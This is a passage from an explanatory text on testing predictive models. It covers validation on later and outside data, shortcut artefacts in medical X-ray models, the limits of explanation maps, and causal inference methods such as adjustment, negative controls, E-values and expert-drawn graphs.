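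Recorded expectations reduce the room for self-deception, but fresh cases are still the main test. The table lists four kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Cases used for the test | What the test can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the same records | Patterns that exist only in the training sample | Leakage, and anything peculiar to that place or period |
| Later cases from the same organisation | Patterns that have since faded | Features that staff fill in after the outcome |
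| Cases from another site | Patterns peculiar to one site's patients, equipment or records | Features that every site fills in after the outcome |
| New cases, scored before their outcomes occur | Features that are not available in time | Changes that happen after the test |

A model can pass a held-out test while relying on a shortcut, since the shortcut is in the held-out cases too. Any of these tests can also be uninformative if the predicted outcome occurs too few times in the test data, even when the total number of cases is large. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil-war model with a reported AUC of 0.85. Its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. A test on 10,000 patients of whom 11 died has the same weakness.

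Testing a model on later cases is closer to how an organisation will use it than testing on a random split. Roth compared random splits with splits by time on 14 datasets with real dates, and the random splits made the models look better by 0.023 on average. The gap was near zero where conditions had not changed.

Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a model that failed on later data. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu activity in the United States from Google searches. Its researchers compared some 50 million search queries with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. They then tested the model on the 2007–08 season, which they had held back, and found a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 the model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. "The Parable of Google Flu" (Lazer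 et al., *Science*, 2014) reported that the model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in early 2013 they were more than double the official figures. Projections from three-week-old official data were more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Chance was only part of the trouble with Google Flu Trends. With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match by luck. Others matched winter more than flu, such as those about high-school basketball, which the builders removed by hand. Google also kept changing its search engine in ways that affected what people typed. The model's failure on later data does not show which of these causes was responsible. The model had earlier passed a test on a full season of data from after the training period, but that season was an ordinary winter much like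 those in the training data, so the test was not demanding.

A test at another site is usually harder to pass, because patients, equipment and record-keeping all differ. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the Epic Sepsis Model had been validated only internally before it performed poorly in an outside test. They add that IBM had validated Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, on narrow, curated cases from a single institution. A pattern that fails elsewhere may still be real at the first hospital. If only that hospital will use the model, its own recent cases are the more relevant test.

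The strongest test is to freeze the model, score new cases as they arrive using only the information available at that moment, and then wait for the outcomes. Staff should not see the scores during the test, because acting on them could change the outcomes. The billing-code models would fail immediately, because the codes they depend on would not exist yet. An organisation that cannot run a long trial can still score new cases for a few days to check that every feature arrives in time.

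## Finding out which features the model relies on

A model built to detect a disease can pass a held-out test by relying on something unrelated to the disease. For example, if most X-rays of patients with pneumonia carry one hospital's tag, a model can score well by detecting the tag. The tag is an artefact, a trace of how someone made or collected the record, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

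### A pneumonia model that could recognise hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A neural network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

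The hospital alone was a good predictor of pneumonia in the combined data. When the researchers ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, ignoring what the images showed, they got an AUC of 0.861. In about 73 per cent of pairs of an image with pneumonia and an image without it, the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so this ranking is correct. In nearly all the other pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right, which adds about 13 percentage points.

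A network could also be trained to identify the hospital from an image, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Maps of the areas that contributed to its answer highlighted the labels that mark a patient's left or right side. Many other areas also contributed, so covering the labels would probably not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital.

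This shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. Networks trained on sets where the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed roughly tenfold did better on held-out images than a network trained on a balanced set. The advantage did not carry over to images from Indiana, which is strong evidence that the networks were using information about which hospital an image came from.

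The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, still well below 0.931. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do clearly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

### Scanners, markers and children's chests

Researchers found similar problems in other medical images. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) describes a model trained to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam. When patients are too ill to stand, staff usually X-ray them in bed, from the front, so the direction is a clue to how ill they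 are. The model trained to ignore it did better than an ordinary one on images from another hospital.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams took their Covid X-rays from one source and their comparison X-rays from another. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most published papers used comparison X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A model could tell these children from adults with Covid by chest size, and the Lombardy researchers argue that such differences may have inflated the reported accuracy. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how DeGrave and colleagues had radiologists check which parts of the images Covid models relied on. The suspect features included left-right markers, arrows, image borders and annotations that appeared in only one dataset.

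Shortcuts also occur outside medicine and imaging. The survey mentions a model in sheet-metal manufacturing that predicted product quality from production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. One reason it gives for shortcuts is that training data contain the right answers but not the right way to reach them. A shortcut may also be less noisy or easier to learn than the real sign. For example, a printed tag looks much the same in every image, while early pneumonia may appear as a faint shadow.

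Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the organisation wants from the model. A bedside X-ray is evidence about the patient's condition, since sicker people are more likely to have one. But the doctor who ordered it already knows how sick the patient is, so a score that only repeats this adds nothing to her decision. Someone who understands the decision has to judge which associations are relevant, because this can't be determined from the data.

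### Five ways to look for a shortcut

The easiest check, which doesn't require a model, is to compare the label with the metadata (how, where and by whom each case was recorded). A single table of pneumonia rates by hospital would have revealed the danger in the combined X-ray data. The surgical AI guidance from Reinke and colleagues, which draws on a panel of 92 experts, recommends such audits. It also recommends that clinicians flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but occur with it because of how a hospital works, such as a device that surgeons use mainly at one stage of a disease. An audit can cover only what somebody recorded, and it shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones the model uses.

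A subgroup test comes closer to that by measuring accuracy only among cases that all lack the artefact or all have it. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed images, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital could not help. Domain experts decide which subgroups to examine and help to interpret a drop, since some cases are harder than others. When Reinke and colleagues re-examined seven algorithms that outline surgical instruments in video, the median overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 lower in frames where instruments crossed. This drop need not involve a shortcut, because crossing instruments are hard to separate.

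Subgroups are often small, and many images may come from the same patient. When Reinke and colleagues accounted for the similarity between video frames from the same operation, the confidence intervals for performance at outlining instruments became more than twice as wide. An analyst should therefore count patients or operations rather than images.

The most direct evidence that a model relies on a feature comes from changing only that feature. Adebayo and colleagues measure the effect of adding an artefact with a "spurious score". They take images that lack the artefact and that the model does not already place in the category associated with it, then add the artefact and calculate the share of images that switch to that category. If adding a hospital tag to 200 hand X-rays makes the model reclassify 180 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

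An expert has to say which alterations should not change the model's output. The 2024 survey gives an example from music, where slightly adjusting or cropping a recording should not change how a model classifies it. Some features are difficult to alter. An analyst can cover a tag but can't retake an old X-ray on a different scanner, so to test for reliance on the scanner, the analyst has to compare subgroups instead.

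Testing the model on data from another site can expose artefacts that nobody suspected, but a drop in accuracy does not show what caused it. In the pneumonia study, for example, people labelled the Indiana images by reading the radiologists' reports, while software extracted the labels for the other two sources. Staff at both sites can point out such differences. They may also know that the sites share a source of artefacts, such as the same make of scanner, which makes a good result less reassuring.

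The remaining method uses explanation maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Thousands of maps are too many to inspect one by one, so software groups similar ones and an expert looks at a few from each group. If the maps in one group all colour the same bottom corner, the expert would check what is printed there. This method can uncover an artefact that nobody had suspected, but only if the artefact is visible and the maps are accurate.

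### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested this on models with deliberate defects. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category, such as all the pre-puberty hands. Then they trained neural networks on these images and used the spurious score to check that the networks relied on the artefact. They counted a model as relying on the artefact if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and category. These cut-offs were for sorting models in an experiment, so a hospital should not treat 0.1 as a safety limit.

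They examined three types of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** produces the coloured maps described above. The researchers tried four versions.
- **Concept activation** starts from examples of something the user chooses, such as images with a tag or images of the wrist. It estimates how strongly that concept affects the score for a category.
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that had the most influence on a particular prediction.

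For feature attribution, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the artefact. They used a similarity measure on which two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. Similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for defective models shown hand X-rays with the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. The maps could reveal a visible tag but not a subtle blur, even when the image contained the blur.

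The maps also gave false warnings, so a team that trusted them might spend weeks repairing a sound model. When the researchers showed tagged hand X-rays to normal models, which ignore the tag, the similarity between the resulting maps and a map marking only the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61.

Concept activation gave fewer false warnings. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes only if someone tested for them, and it missed the blur even when someone tested for it. Scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the problem. Training-point ranking also depended on knowing what to look for, because the user had to start from an image with the artefact and notice that the top-ranked training images had it too.

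Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The researchers concluded that the maps would not alert such a person, but their figures don't clearly support this. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between maps from defective and normal models was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. An engineer with only one model, though, has no normal version to compare it with.

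Their study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is a more direct test. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, defective model | Informed, normal model | Informed, defective model |
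|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed participants, those who saw maps or concept scores rated the defective model 3, one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations made people somewhat warier, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and an organisation cannot count on someone who feels neutral about a defective model to stop it. Only informed participants who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

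Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They put every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy, and the attribution maps marked the background. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal-classification models. With two kinds of map, the median rating was 2 for a model with a shortcut and 4 for a normal model, while with a third kind it was 3 for both. Most testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model.

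The same participants were firmer about a model trained on mislabelled images (medians of 1, 2 and 1), mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut can give the right answer on every image a tester sees, as long as each image contains the artefact.

Neither study tested radiologists judging X-rays, who might notice more than people looking at dogs. Both studies found that maps can still reveal a visible artefact when someone already suspects it, which is how DeGrave and colleagues' radiologists used them. To check for a suspected artefact, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and explaining the score for the category associated with it. A map of an untagged X-ray, or of the score for a different category, can fail to reveal the problem.

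These experiments covered image models and the explanation methods of 2020 to 2022. Their figures do not carry over to newer methods, such as explanations written by language models, but an organisation can test those with the same design. It would plant an artefact in the training data, use the spurious score to confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation mentions it without a hint. If the model relies on a tag but the explanation discusses only the lungs, the explanation has failed.

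### Listing suspects before testing

Most of these tests require a suspected feature to test, so much of what an organisation finds depends on its list of suspected features. Experts should write down this list, like their other expectations, before they see any maps or results.

The Dutch transport inspectorate followed roughly this order when it built a model to choose vehicles for roadside checks. *Exploring the Role of Domain Experts*, by Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues, describes a first session in which seven inspectors listed and ranked the signs they look for, and a second in which four inspectors discussed which records mattered. The data scientists revised the features to cover types of freight, the timing of violations, maintenance and overloading. The paper reports slightly better performance and less overfitting to biased inspection records. These inspectors listed real signs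 of a violation, but data scientists could use a similar session to ask which features of the records are artefacts.

The project's last session shows why asking experts to approve the finished model's output is a poor substitute. Three inspectors reviewed eight vehicles and agreed with the model on all of them, although five of its predictions were high-confidence errors. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that those five vehicles may have been risky even though the inspection found no violation. But the model learned from past inspections, so its predictions may also reflect the inspectors' mistaken beliefs about which vehicles to suspect. Eight vehicles are too few to determine which explanation is right.

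The following procedure combines these lessons with advice from Reinke and colleagues, who offer it as a non-exhaustive set of good practices to choose from.

1. People who know how the records come about write down possible artefacts, and say which label each might accompany and why. For X-rays, this means radiologists, the radiographers who take the images and whoever assembled the dataset.
2. Analysts compare each suspect with the label in the training data. Suspects that are equally common under every label can wait, because the model has little to gain from them.
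3. For the others, analysts alter the feature if they can and use subgroups if they can't. They decide in advance how large a change will count as reliance.
4. If the artefact is visible, they can use an attribution map or concept activation as a further check.
5. They look for artefacts that nobody listed, using data from another site and clusters of maps, and put anything they find through the same tests.
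6. The domain experts decide whether the model may rely on each feature it turns out to use.

For a pneumonia model, part of the list might look like this.

| Suspected artefact | Why it might accompany pneumonia | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | One hospital contributed most of the pneumonia cases | Measure accuracy within each hospital |
| Left-right marker | Its style differs between hospitals | Cover it and score the image again |
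| Bedside X-ray | Staff use it for patients too ill to stand | Measure accuracy among bedside X-rays only |
| Child's chest | The comparison images came from a children's hospital | Measure accuracy among adults only |

Suspect features are hardest to list when people can't see them. The 2024 survey describes an automated method that removes coarse or fine detail from images, one frequency band at a time, and measures how much the model's performance drops. This can reveal that the model relies on a texture no radiologist would have thought to name, but a radiologist would still have to judge whether the texture is related to the disease.

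If the model relies on an artefact, the most thorough remedy is to collect data in which the artefact varies within every category, as Reinke and colleagues recommend. A hospital that cannot do this can cover the artefact or train the model to ignore it, as Janizek and Erion did with the direction of the beam. Either way, analysts need to repeat the tests on the new model, because it may have switched to another artefact. For example, a model that can no longer use the left-right marker may still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image.

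## Testing whether a real pattern is causal

A pattern can be real, hold at other sites and not be an artefact, yet still mislead someone who wants to act on it. Suppose an employer's model shows that staff who see the company counsellor take more sick leave than other staff. At least four explanations fit this pattern, and an analyst can draw each one as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

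| Explanation | How it could produce the pattern | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The counsellor advises people to take time off | counselling → sick leave |
| Reverse cause | The personnel office sends people to the counsellor after a long absence | sick leave → counselling |
| Confounder | A bullying manager drives people to both | counselling ← manager → sick leave |
| Selection | The data come from a voluntary survey, and people with both were the keenest to answer | counselling → answering ← sick leave |

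Several of these can be true at once, but changing the counselling service would change sick leave only if the first is true. The model doesn't help us tell which are true. Rayegan and Menzies (2026), in *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?*, point out that decision trees usually pick features by the strength of their association with the outcome, so a confounded feature can become a prominent rule as easily as a cause can.

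### A harmless drug that looks deadly

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors gave a sedative to 200 of the mild cases and 800 of the severe ones. Whether or not patients received the sedative, 5 per cent of the mild cases and 30 per cent of the severe cases died.

| | Died with the sedative | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
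| Severe | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Twenty-five per cent of sedated patients died, compared with 10 per cent of the others, although the sedative had no effect on deaths. Severity was a confounder because sicker patients were more likely both to be given the sedative and to die. A larger sample would measure the two death rates more precisely but would not remove the confounding.

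Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of an outcome Y among cases observed with X = x. They write P(Y | do(X = x)) for its probability if somebody set X to x for everyone. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard adjustment formula for getting from records to the second quantity:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z of the confounder Z

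The analyst takes the death rate at each level of severity and weights it by that level's share of all patients. With the sedative, this gives 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 17.5 per cent. The sum is the same without the sedative, so the estimated effect is zero. The crude rate of 25 per cent came from weighting by the mix of severity among sedated patients, 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8.

The formula works only if Z covers every confounder and both options occur at every level of Z. Either condition can fail with debt write-downs, an example that Moral Hernández, Higuera-Cabañes and Ibraín (2026) consider in *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments*. In a write-down, a bank forgives part of a debt in exchange for immediate repayment of the rest. Clients in worse financial health usually get larger reductions, so a comparison that ignores financial health could make large reductions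 look useless. Adjusting for financial health would correct this if the bank had measured it well. But if staff never offer large reductions to healthier clients, the bank has no data on how those clients would respond to them.

To find such gaps, Moral Hernández and colleagues estimate how likely each kind of client was to receive a reduction in a given range, and flag the ranges where that probability is close to zero. The bank can then exclude those clients and limit its conclusions to the rest, or include them by extrapolating from assumptions it cannot check. They validated the method on synthetic data, so their results illustrate how to use it but are not evidence about the effects of write-downs.

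### Adjusting for the wrong thing

The same table could also arise if the patients were all alike at first, doctors gave the sedative to half of them at random, and the drug made many of them severely ill. Severity would then be an intermediate step (sedative → severity → death), and the crude gap of 15 percentage points would be the drug's real effect. Adjusting for severity would again reduce the gap to zero, hiding the 150 deaths the drug causes among every 1,000 patients who take it.

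Both histories produce the same numbers, so no calculation on this table can tell them apart. A nurse who knows whether staff recorded severity before or after giving the sedative could say which history is correct.

Adjusting for a common effect has the opposite result, creating a link where none exists. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims. It gets a tip-off about 100 of them, and 100 lack a document. The two problems are unrelated, so 10 claims have both. The office investigates all 190 claims with either problem. Among investigated claims, 10 per cent of those with a tip-off lack a document, compared with all of those without one. An analyst who had only the investigation files might conclude that tip-offs are a sign of complete paperwork. An analyst who had all 1,000 claims and adjusted for whether each was investigated would make the same mistake.

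Adjusting for every recorded variable is therefore a bad rule. A better rule is to adjust for variables that came before the feature and influence both it and the outcome, and to leave out any that the feature or the outcome influences. Applying this rule still requires a causal graph, because an earlier variable can be the common effect of two unrecorded causes.

### Tests in order of cost

An organisation can usually start with records it already has. The table runs from the cheapest test to the most expensive.

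| Test | What it assumes | What would count against a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and dose | The recorded dates are right, and more of the cause does more harm | The outcome came first, or larger doses go with no more harm |
| Negative control | The control has the same confounders, but the feature cannot affect it | The pattern is just as strong in the control |
| Sensitivity analysis | Someone can judge how strong a missing confounder might be | A confounder of plausible strength could explain the whole pattern |
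| Natural experiment | Something outside the case changed the feature and affected the outcome in no other way | The feature changed and the outcome did not |
| Randomised trial | Chance alone decided who got the action, and few people dropped out | The groups differ by too little to matter, with a narrow margin of error |

The first test is better at ruling out a cause than at confirming one, because a confounder can produce what looks like a dose effect. At the bank, for example, the clients in most trouble get the largest reductions. The absence of a dose effect is stronger evidence, unless the harm starts only above some threshold.

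Influenza vaccination gives a good example of a negative control. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) found that vaccinated older people had 0.56 times the risk of dying during the flu season that unvaccinated older people had. But they had only 0.39 times the risk before the season began, when there was hardly any flu to protect them from. Healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated. The vaccine may still work, but the simple comparison exaggerates how well.

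Some analysis software offers "placebo" checks, which are easy to confuse with this. Moral Hernández and colleagues replace the real treatment with random values and check that the estimated effect disappears. They also add a random variable to the adjustment and check that the estimate does not change. These checks catch mistakes in the calculation, but a badly confounded analysis would pass both. For example, if an analyst did not adjust for severity and replaced the sedative with a coin toss, the false effect would disappear because a coin toss is unrelated to how ill a patient is.

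For confounders that nobody measured, the analyst can calculate an E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR instead. The sedative has a crude ratio of 2.5, so E = 2.5 + √3.75, or about 4.4. A single confounder that was 4.4 times as common among sedated patients, and that multiplied the risk of death by 4.4, could explain the whole pattern. If one of these two strengths is lower, the other must be higher. A confounder with strengths a and b is strong enough if ab/(a + b − 1) is at least RR. Severity was four times as common among the sedated (80 against 20 per cent) and raised the risk of death sixfold, which gives 24/9, or about 2.7. This is above 2.5, so severity is strong enough to explain the pattern.

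An analyst should do the same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, here about 2.0, which lowers the E-value to about 3.5. Whether that is reassuring depends on the subject. It isn't in a hospital, because severity of illness is often a stronger confounder than that. The E-value also accounts only for confounding, so a pattern caused by selection can still have a high E-value.

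Courts that assign cases to judges by rota provide a natural experiment. Suppose a strict judge detains 50 per cent of defendants and a lenient one 30 per cent, and that 34 per cent of the first judge's defendants later reoffend against 30 per cent of the second's. The judge is then what statisticians call an instrument. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in detention, 4/20, gives an estimate that detention raises reoffending by 20 percentage points. (This applies to defendants whom the strict judge would detain and the lenient one release, and it assumes that there are none the other way round.)

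*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the three assumptions behind such estimates. The instrument must have a strong link to the feature, must affect the outcome only through that feature, and must be unrelated to any confounder. The court's figures can confirm the link, and the rota makes the third assumption believable. The second is harder to check. If strict judges also hand down longer sentences, those could account for the reoffending, and someone who works in the court is more likely than the analyst to know whether they do.

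A randomised trial needs the fewest assumptions, but people often misread what it tested. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence for the advising programme as a whole, but it does not show that any feature in the data causes students to drop out. By contrast, an observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin suggested weak or no effects.

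Liu and colleagues describe an earlier pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so comparing the groups with and without the tool could not show whether its suggestions were any good. To test a feature's effect, a trial has to vary that feature, which is impossible for some features, such as age.

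### Why an important feature need not be a cause

Model builders often list the features that mattered most to a score, and readers easily mistake this for a list of causes. SHAP values, a popular way to make such lists, split the difference between one case's score and the average score into a share for each feature. A feature's share is the change in the expected score when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

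In the hospital example, a model that uses only the sedative predicts a 25 per cent risk of death for a sedated patient. The average is 17.5 per cent, so the sedative's SHAP value is +7.5 percentage points, even though its true effect in the first history is zero.

A better model also uses severity, and predicts 30 per cent for every severely ill patient, sedated or not. For a sedated, severely ill patient, one common version of SHAP gives the sedative a value of 0, while another, which accounts for the correlation between features, gives it 3.75. The SHAP values are the same in the second history, where the drug's true effect is 15 points, because they are calculated only from the model and the records, which have not changed.

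The same caution applies when analysts test for shortcuts by altering a feature and watching the score. Deleting the sedative from a patient's record shows them how the model responds, but not what would have happened to the patient without the drug.

Lists of important features are also unstable. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, trained 20 decision trees on each of 127 datasets, mostly from software engineering, changing only the random seed. Better settings made the trees' predictions agree on nearly five times as many test cases, but the trees still differed about as much as before in the features they used. The researchers advise against treating any single tree's features as the explanation for its recommendation. They also describe an earlier study that used regression to estimate how much work software projects take, fitting it to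 20 samples of the same data. About six coefficients changed sign between samples, so the same factor seemed to increase the work in one sample and reduce it in another.

An importance list is still useful as a list of candidates. A feature near the top is worth testing if the organisation could change it.

### Graphs that experts draw

Someone has to draw the graph that adjustment requires. Moral Hernández and colleagues let algorithms produce a first draft, which experts correct. The experts remove arrows that point from later events to earlier ones, judge whether the others are plausible, settle directions that the algorithm left open, and add links it missed. The work grows quickly with the number of variables, since 10 variables make 45 pairs to consider and 40 make 780.

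Data can reveal some errors in a causal graph. If severity is the only reason sedated patients die more often, then the sedative and death should be unrelated among equally ill patients. If a link remains, the graph lacks an arrow or a confounder, or the hospital has measured severity badly. Finding no link is weaker evidence, because there would also be no link if the sedative killed patients by making their illness more severe.

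*Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) describes how one such graph changed. Fenton and Neil found that many software projects with few known faults before release failed often afterwards, contrary to what reliability engineers had assumed. They added testing effort and later use to the graph, which explained this, because engineers don't find faults in software they haven't tested.

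The new graph makes sense, but Hulse and colleagues note that it had not been validated empirically. An expert who keeps revising a graph until it fits has the same problem as an analyst who tries 30 analyses and reports one. Hulse and colleagues accept revision if its rules were set before anyone analysed the data. Testing the revised graph on new cases is safer still.

There is little evidence on how far experts agree. Lin and colleagues asked 20 people to score how strongly one variable influences another, using pairs from a textbook network on lung disease with eight variables, such as smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness. They nearly agreed on some pairs, but their scores varied widely on others. Some people gave mostly extreme scores, while others were more cautious. The survey asked only for causal judgements, so it is unclear how many of the 20 had medical training.

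Rayegan and Menzies published a protocol for a larger comparison in February 2026, before collecting any data. For each of four software tasks, 15 to 20 qualified experts would rate the impact of every feature as none, mild or certain. Rayegan and Menzies planned to compare disagreement among the experts with disagreement among 20 decision trees. The July paper by Rayegan and colleagues reports results for the models but not for the experts.

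### Graphs that algorithms find

Algorithms can also search for a graph without an expert. Many test which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed, and delete the arrows between them. All of these algorithms depend on assumptions. Hulse and colleagues explain that the PC algorithm needs every common cause to be in the data, while FCI allows for missing ones and marks where they might be. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score, and usually assumes straight-line relationships with normally distributed noise. LiNGAM also assumes straight-line relationships but needs noise that is not normally distributed, which lets it work out the direction of some arrows that the others cannot.

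Without such extra assumptions, a search can rule out some graphs but often leaves more than one. The two histories of the sedative fit the table equally well, and so does a third in which every arrow runs from death to sedation. A common effect is easier to recognise, because its causes are unrelated overall but become related once the analyst holds it fixed. Lin and colleagues cite the ambiguity between graphs as a reason to supplement the search with experiments or expert knowledge.

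In practice the graphs also vary a great deal. Hulse and colleagues randomly picked one of 23 software datasets and two of these four algorithms, and repeated this 100 times. In the median comparison, the two algorithms agreed on a quarter of all the arrows that either drew. Some disagreement is expected between methods with different assumptions, and the researchers say that their random design may overstate the problem. But a single algorithm can also give contradictory results. The PC algorithm's graph showed bugs leading to longer code in one version of a program, and longer code leading to bugs in a later version.

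Removing a random tenth of the data changed the graphs less. The average overlap between graphs, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.29 for LiNGAM on project-management data to 0.84 for the PC algorithm on data about software faults. Hulse and colleagues recommend checking that a conclusion holds across the many graphs that the same data could produce. This check removes fragile arrows, but a strong unmeasured confounder would produce the same false arrow in sample after sample.

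In a more modest approach published in July 2026, Rayegan and colleagues removed any feature whose link with the outcome disappeared once another feature was held fixed, then built a tree from the rest. Filtering did not noticeably affect performance. The two versions ranked top on 124 and 122 of the 127 datasets. The filtered trees ranked top for stability on 69 datasets, compared with 59 for the unfiltered trees. Repeated runs agreed on 2,390 of 12,700 test cases with filtering and 1,740 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

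They call the method causal only in the sense that it screens for confounders. The February protocol acknowledges that such a filter cannot establish the direction of causation. In the hospital example, the link between the sedative and death disappears once severity is held fixed, so the filter would remove the sedative both in the first history, where the drug is harmless, and in the second, where it caused 150 deaths.

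### Pooling judgements from people and language models

Since no single expert knows every part of a large system, Lin and colleagues propose combining causal judgements from many contributors. Their position paper mostly argues for a research programme rather than reporting one. They distinguish how much of the causal graph a contributor knows, how often she is right, how confident she is and whether she is answering in good faith. A lung specialist may be reliable about smoking but know nothing about the effects of foreign travel, so a project should record her silence on travel as missing data, not as "no effect".

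Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Someone who thinks smoking causes breathlessness through lung disease will probably say no when asked whether smoking directly causes breathlessness, but yes when asked whether it comes before breathlessness in the chain of causes. Lin and colleagues think the second kind of question works better with imperfect experts, because their mistakes produce contradictions that an analyst can spot.

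They also simulated five experts, one good, three moderate and one poor, on a medical network of 37 variables. Giving more weight to the accurate experts recovered the causal order more clearly than a simple average did. A real organisation would first have to find out which of its experts are accurate, for example by including questions whose answers it already knows.

Pooling judgements helps most when people make different mistakes. If five doctors each independently have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a causal arrow, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If all five learned the same error from the same textbook, the majority is no better than one of them. Contributors should therefore answer separately before any discussion, and a team should include people with different training.

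This problem is more acute with language models, because they learn from much the same literature as the experts. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that a method based on GPT-4 chose the right causal direction for 97 per cent of the pairs in a standard test, such as altitude and temperature. But the pairs had long been public, and choosing a direction is easier than deciding whether there is any link. The result is also weak evidence about current models, or about the referral habits of one particular hospital.

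Lin and colleagues treat language models as imperfect experts whose answers can contain made-up facts, be inconsistent, or confuse association with cause. They have started a public collection of causal ratings from people and language models on the same networks, but do not compare the two sets of ratings in their paper. They recommend checking a model's answers for consistency, comparing several models, and having people verify the results.

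An organisation can use a language model more safely to add to its list of possible confounders than to decide which causal links are real. A suggestion such as "severity of illness" is easy to check, and the staff who keep the records can say whether and when anyone measured it.

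## Judging a single flagged case

Even if an organisation has tested every pattern in its model, someone has to decide what to do about the patient, claimant or suspect whose score is above the threshold. The probability that a flag is correct depends on how accurate the model is and how common the condition is, and other evidence about the case can raise or lower it. Whether that probability is high enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false flag and from ignoring a correct one.

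### How often a flag is correct

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score 10,000 patients, of whom 2 per cent have the condition. The model flags 80 per cent of patients with the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of those without it unflagged (its specificity).

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
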